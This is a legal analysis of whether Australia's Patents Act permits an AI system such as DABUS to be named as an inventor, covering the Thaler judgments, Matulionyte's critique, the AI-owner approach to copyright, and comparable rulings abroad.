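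IP Australia's 2026 consultation paper sets out 13 reform proposals and six issues for further investigation, and none concerns AI inventors. The omission is understandable because the agency chose measures it considered relatively simple and uncontroversial, such as letting patent attorneys supervise junior staff remotely. The agency updated the examiners' manual again in July 2026 after a public consultation, but its *Consultation response and updated Patent Manual release* (2026) concerns computer-implemented inventions, where the dispute is over what kinds of things can be patented.

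In the October 2025 newsletter of the Asian Patent Attorneys Association (APAA, 2025), Australian practitioners predicted disputes over who invented things developed with generative AI unless legislation clarifies the matter.

Matulionyte's recommendation has its best chance of being taken up in a broader review of patents and trade marks, which IP Australia said in a 2025 letter would begin by the end of 2026. IP Australia promised to consult stakeholders extensively and use the latest economic research, which is close to the process she asked for. It did not list AI inventorship among the possible topics, but it left the review's scope open. It also suggested raising the standard for an inventive step, which would affect AI-generated inventions whoever the law names as their inventor.

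## Whether Australia's Patents Act allows an AI inventor

Until lawmakers change the Patents Act, the status of AI inventors in Australia depends on how courts read section 15(1). Under that section, only a person who fits one of four paragraphs can receive a patent:

| Paragraph | Who can receive the patent | Ordinary example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (a) | The inventor | An engineer who devises a valve at home |
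| (b) | Someone entitled to have the patent assigned to them once it exists | The employer of an engineer who devises a valve at work |
| (c) | Someone who derives title to the invention from the inventor or from a person in (b) | A company that buys the invention from the engineer |
| (d) | The legal representative of a dead person in (a), (b) or (c) | The engineer's executor |

Thaler accepted that DABUS could not receive a patent because it is not a person. The parties disputed whether he could himself qualify under section 15(1)(b) or (c) when the supposed inventor was a machine.

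### The primary judge's reading

In the Federal Court of Australia's 2021 judgment, the primary judge began by noting that "inventor" is an agent noun. "Computer" once meant a person who did calculations and now means a machine, and he thought "inventor" could change in the same way. "We are both created and create," he wrote. "Why cannot our own creations also create?" He gave little weight to dictionary definitions, which he called "old millennium usages".

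The agent-noun argument shows little more than that English allows a machine to be called an inventor. "Borrower" is also an agent noun, but nobody thinks a machine can borrow money. "Computer" changed its meaning because people started using it for machines, and the Deputy Commissioner had noted that he had no evidence of a similar change in "inventor".

The judge also compared "inventor" with "manner of manufacture", a phrase from England's Statute of Monopolies of 1624 that the Act uses to determine what kinds of things can be patented. Courts have widened the phrase's meaning as technology has changed, and the judge asked why the concept of an inventor should not evolve as well. But widening "inventor" does more than bring new kinds of technology into the patent system, as widening "manner of manufacture" does. It also affects who can claim a patent, because section 15(1) uses the word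 to identify those people.

He therefore had to show that somebody could still receive the patent. He read the four paragraphs as separate classes of people and accepted that DABUS fell outside paragraph (a).

The judge thought paragraph (b) requires only that the applicant would be entitled to have the patent assigned to them if it were granted, so it does not require an inventor. For example, if a third party steals an employee's invention and patents it, the employer can sue to have the patent assigned, and the inventor takes no part in that assignment. The judge reasoned that a contract or a theft could give somebody a similar right to an AI system's invention. He considered the fractal container and the light to be Thaler's, much as an animal's young belong to its owner.

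For (c), the judge gave "derives" its ordinary meaning of obtains or acquires. Thaler possessed the invention and had got it from a machine he owned and controlled, so on the face of it he had derived title from DABUS. The judge did not think DABUS had to own the invention first, or that anyone had to assign it. He found that two earlier appeal decisions, which traced the right to a patent back to the inventor, did not apply.

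Kluwer Patent Blog's *Robots are taking over the patent world* (2021) summarises Justice Beach's view as being that Thaler could in principle be granted a patent under at least section 15(1)(c), and potentially section 15(1)(b). The judge did not have to decide whether Thaler would get one. He thought the question of who could receive the patent was some years away, and that Thaler only had to name an inventor for now. If the regulation did require a human name, he would have read it as "the name of a human inventor (if applicable)".

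### Matulionyte's objection

Matulionyte calls the expanded application of the Act, "and especially s 15(1)", an "over-reach that is not consistent with the current law". Her abstract does not go through the paragraphs one by one, but her objection is much more convincing for some of them than for others. (The comparison that follows is based on the wording of the section and is not an argument from her abstract.)

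The objection does not affect (a), since the judge agreed that DABUS could not use it, or (d), since nobody had died.

The judge's reading of (b) is easier to defend. Paragraph (b) does not mention the inventor, although (c) does. The Patents Act 1952 had a similar provision for people entitled to an assignment, but it applied only where the patent would be granted on an application by someone else on the Act's list, which began with "the actual inventor". The drafters of the 1990 Act left out that condition, so it is at least arguable that (b) now applies without it.

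His theft example is less helpful because the employer can recover the patent through its contract with the employee, a human inventor. If someone stole the design of the fractal container, Thaler could trace his claim only to his computer.

"Over-reach" seems most apt for paragraph (c), which requires title to come "from the inventor", because on the judge's own account DABUS never had any title. When you buy a drink from a vending machine, you get title to it from the company that stocked the machine. The comparison with animals has the same problem, because a farmer owns a calf by owning the cow, and the cow transfers nothing. The Deputy Commissioner had already rejected Thaler's fruit-tree analogy on this ground.

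The best answer to Matulionyte is that it was the Commissioner who stretched the Act, by adding the word "human". The judge cited a High Court principle that courts should not read limitations into a statutory definition unless its terms or context clearly require them. The principle fits awkwardly, because the Act does not define "inventor". But courts do often apply old words to things lawmakers never imagined. This is a reasonable argument that a machine can be an inventor, but it does not explain how Thaler got title to the invention from one.

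### The Full Court's reasoning

In the Federal Court of Australia's 2022 judgment, the five appeal judges started with the purpose of the regulation that required Thaler to name an inventor. According to the government's explanatory statement, that purpose is to make sure that the applicant's entitlement to a patent is clear. The judges therefore gave "inventor" the same meaning in the regulation as in section 15(1), which governs entitlement.

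This step strongly influenced the outcome. If the name is meant to show how the applicant became entitled to the patent, naming something from which no one can acquire a right does not serve that purpose. "DABUS" might be enough if the patent office wanted the name only for its records.

The court then turned to the history of the Statute of Monopolies, which allowed 14-year patents for the "true and first Inventor". The judges quoted an 1835 English case in which Chief Justice Tindal described a patent as a reward for both the inventor's ingenuity and the benefit to the public. Someone who took an invention from another person or from a book was not its true and first inventor, even if the public had not known of it before.

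As an exception, English law once treated a person who brought an invention home from abroad as its inventor, even though that person had not devised it. The court explained that travel was dangerous and that importing an invention was considered as valuable a service as making one. Later Patents Acts ended the practice.

The law once granted patents to importers for supplying the public with inventions from elsewhere, which is a better precedent for Thaler than the court's brief discussion suggests. But the law treated the importer, a human being, as the inventor, whereas Thaler insisted that he was not the inventor.

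The Patents Act 1903 and the Patents Act 1952 both listed who could apply for a patent. Each list began with the "actual inventor" and included others such as the inventor's assignee, a dead inventor's legal representative, and someone who had learned of the invention from an inventor living overseas. The court concluded that only someone with legal personality could be the actual inventor under these Acts, because a machine cannot assign anything or leave a legal representative.

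The court found no sign that lawmakers meant to change this in 1990. The advisory report behind the new Act did not recommend it, and neither the parliamentary speeches nor the explanatory memoranda suggested it. One memorandum described patents as available only to the inventor or "a person deriving rights from the inventor". This answers the argument from the missing words in (b) fairly well, although the description begins with "Broadly" and so was not meant to be exact.

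With this background, the judges read section 15(1) as a chain that starts with a human being:

- In (a), the inventor is a natural person. The Deputy Commissioner had thought that "person" here could include a company, and the court disagreed.
- In (b), the first assignment has to come from the inventor, and something without a legal identity cannot assign a patent.
- In (c), "inventor" has the same meaning as in (a). The court doubted that Parliament would have used the word in two senses.
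- In (d), the legal representative acts for a dead person from one of the other paragraphs.

The court required a legal link between the human inventor and whoever first becomes entitled to the patent, so it considered it "not to the point" that Thaler might own whatever DABUS produced. The judges also found that no other section of the Act that uses "inventor" conflicted with their reading.

The court's treatment of (a) is the least convincing part of its reasoning. A rule that a patent can go to "a person who is the inventor" does not imply that every inventor is a person, just as a rule that a pension can go to a resident who is a veteran does not imply that every veteran is a resident. The word "person" also comes before all four paragraphs, and it must include companies in (b) and (c). So the court gave "person" two meanings while objecting to two meanings for "inventor". But the argument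 can still hold without this step, because the court also relied on the history and the need for a legal relationship with the inventor.

The court also relied on *D'Arcy v Myriad Genetics* (2015), a High Court case about patents on isolated genetic material, in which the majority said that an invention must be "something brought about by human action". QLS Proctor, a magazine for Queensland lawyers, criticised the primary judge for not considering this passage. The passage is fairly weak evidence that an inventor must be human, because the High Court was distinguishing things people make from things they find in nature and had no reason to think about machine inventors. The Full Court acknowledged that the context was different.

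The primary judge also said that no ground of invalidity depends on the absence of an inventor, as quoted in IPWatchdog's *DABUS Scores Again with Win on AI Inventorship Question in Australia Court* (2021). But a court can revoke a patent if its owner was not entitled to it, and on the Full Court's reading nobody is entitled unless there is a human inventor.

The Full Court thus agreed with Matulionyte that section 15(1) does not allow AI inventors. It did not rely on her first objection, about autonomy, and left open whether a human had invented the container and the light. Its reasoning is more durable than hers because her autonomy objection gets weaker as AI systems need less human help, while the court's reading would exclude even a machine that needed none.

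The court did not directly answer the agent-noun argument. It relied on earlier cases that describe an inventor as a person, but admitted that their use of the word "person" did not settle whether a machine could be an inventor.

The ruling restored the Deputy Commissioner's decision, so Thaler's application lapsed. He then asked the High Court for special leave, the permission a party needs to appeal there. Patentology reported that Justices Gordon, Edelman and Gleeson refused it on 11 November 2022 and ordered him to pay costs. The Full Court's reading therefore remains the law, but a refusal of special leave sets no precedent, and the High Court has never ruled on whether a machine can be an inventor.

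### The AI-owner approach

In their *SCRIPTed* article, Matulionyte and Lee asked whether the "AI-owner approach" they drew from the English High Court's DABUS judgment would work better for copyright than ownership by the software's developer or by its user.

Courts had given different answers on who, if anyone, is the author of material generated by software. In *Nova v Mazooma*, an English case about a coin-operated pool game, the judge held that the programmer was the author of the images on the screen, because the player had only played the game. A Chinese court gave the technology company Tencent copyright in a stock-market article that its Dreamwriter software had written in two minutes. The court found the article original because of the developers' choices of data, templates and training. In *Feilin v Baidu*, the Beijing Internet Court decided that neither the programmer nor the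 user was the author of a report that a legal database had generated from the user's keywords. It suggested that the user should still have some rights, because the user had more reason to use and circulate the report.

Matulionyte and Lee concluded that neither alternative works in every case, because the contributions of developers and users vary so much. An owner rule removes the need to measure those contributions and makes awkward shared ownership less likely. For example, if a musician made a song with Google's Magenta system and co-owned it with Google, each might need the other's permission to license it.

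Matulionyte and Lee recognised a problem with the AI-owner approach when one company owns a system and another uses it. A media company that licenses an article-writing system, for example, will expect to own the articles. One solution, which Justice Smith may have had in mind, would be to require the owner to control the system as well. They rejected this because if one company owned the system and another controlled it, neither would qualify and nobody would own the output. They preferred to rely on contracts, and on competition between AI suppliers to keep the terms acceptable. On that basis, they judged the AI-owner approach a workable default rule for copyright.

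Relying on contracts is a weakness because the people who most need to change the default may be the least able to do so. Matulionyte and Lee themselves noted that ordinary users have little power to negotiate, especially when a service is free.

Matulionyte's criticism of the Australian ruling is in some tension with what Matulionyte and Lee said about patents. They argued that a company that bought DABUS should own its inventions even if it contributed nothing to them, just as the buyer of a garden owns the apples. The primary judge used almost the same reasoning to bring Thaler within section 15(1), and Matulionyte calls the result an over-reach. Still, one can believe that the owner of an AI system ought to own its output and that section 15(1) does not currently achieve this.

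Her positions are consistent if only lawmakers can introduce the AI-owner approach for patents. They would also be consistent if the owner could be named as the inventor, a possibility that she and Lee thought the English judge had left open. Naming the owner as inventor would fit her view that humans contribute significantly to what AI systems invent.

Thaler has since tried naming himself as the inventor in Britain. In December 2023 the UK Supreme Court held that a few people other than the inventor can receive a patent, such as the inventor's employer, but that the owner of a machine is not one of them, according to RPC's *UK Supreme Court rejects AI as “inventor” under the Patents Act*. Two days later, he named himself as inventor in a related application while still stating that DABUS had conceived the invention, according to The IPKat's *No take-backs for Thaler on AI inventorship claim*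 (2025). He lost again in the English High Court in 2025. Mishcon de Reya's *The inventor identity crisis* (2025) interprets the ruling to mean that owning a machine does not, by itself, entitle anyone to its inventions. An owner who could honestly claim to have devised the invention would be in a different position.

After the British ruling, Matulionyte returned to AI inventorship in *AI is not an Inventor* (2025). She argued that requiring human inventors might discourage the development of AI that invents autonomously, but would keep people actively involved in inventing and foster human ingenuity. She also argued that the law needs new ways to decide who owns AI-assisted inventions and to check who really invented something. Her abstract covers the British decision but not the Australian reversal.

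### Other patent systems in 2026

Most patent systems that have considered DABUS still require a human inventor. In the United States, the Federal Circuit ruled against Thaler in 2022, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023 (Crouch, *No Patent for Robot Inventions*, 2023). The European Patent Office's appeal board held in December 2021 that an inventor must have legal capacity (Managing IP, *This week in IP*). It also rejected Thaler's fallback request to name no inventor and claim the patent as the "owner and creator" of DABUS (Just Patent Law, *J 8/20*, 2022). Germany requires very little of the human inventor, and South Africa has granted a patent that names DABUS. A few countries have looser rules for all applicants. Abbott's project reports that Israel and Austria do not require applicants to disclose an inventor, and that Cyprus and Monaco have said they allow a company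 to be one.
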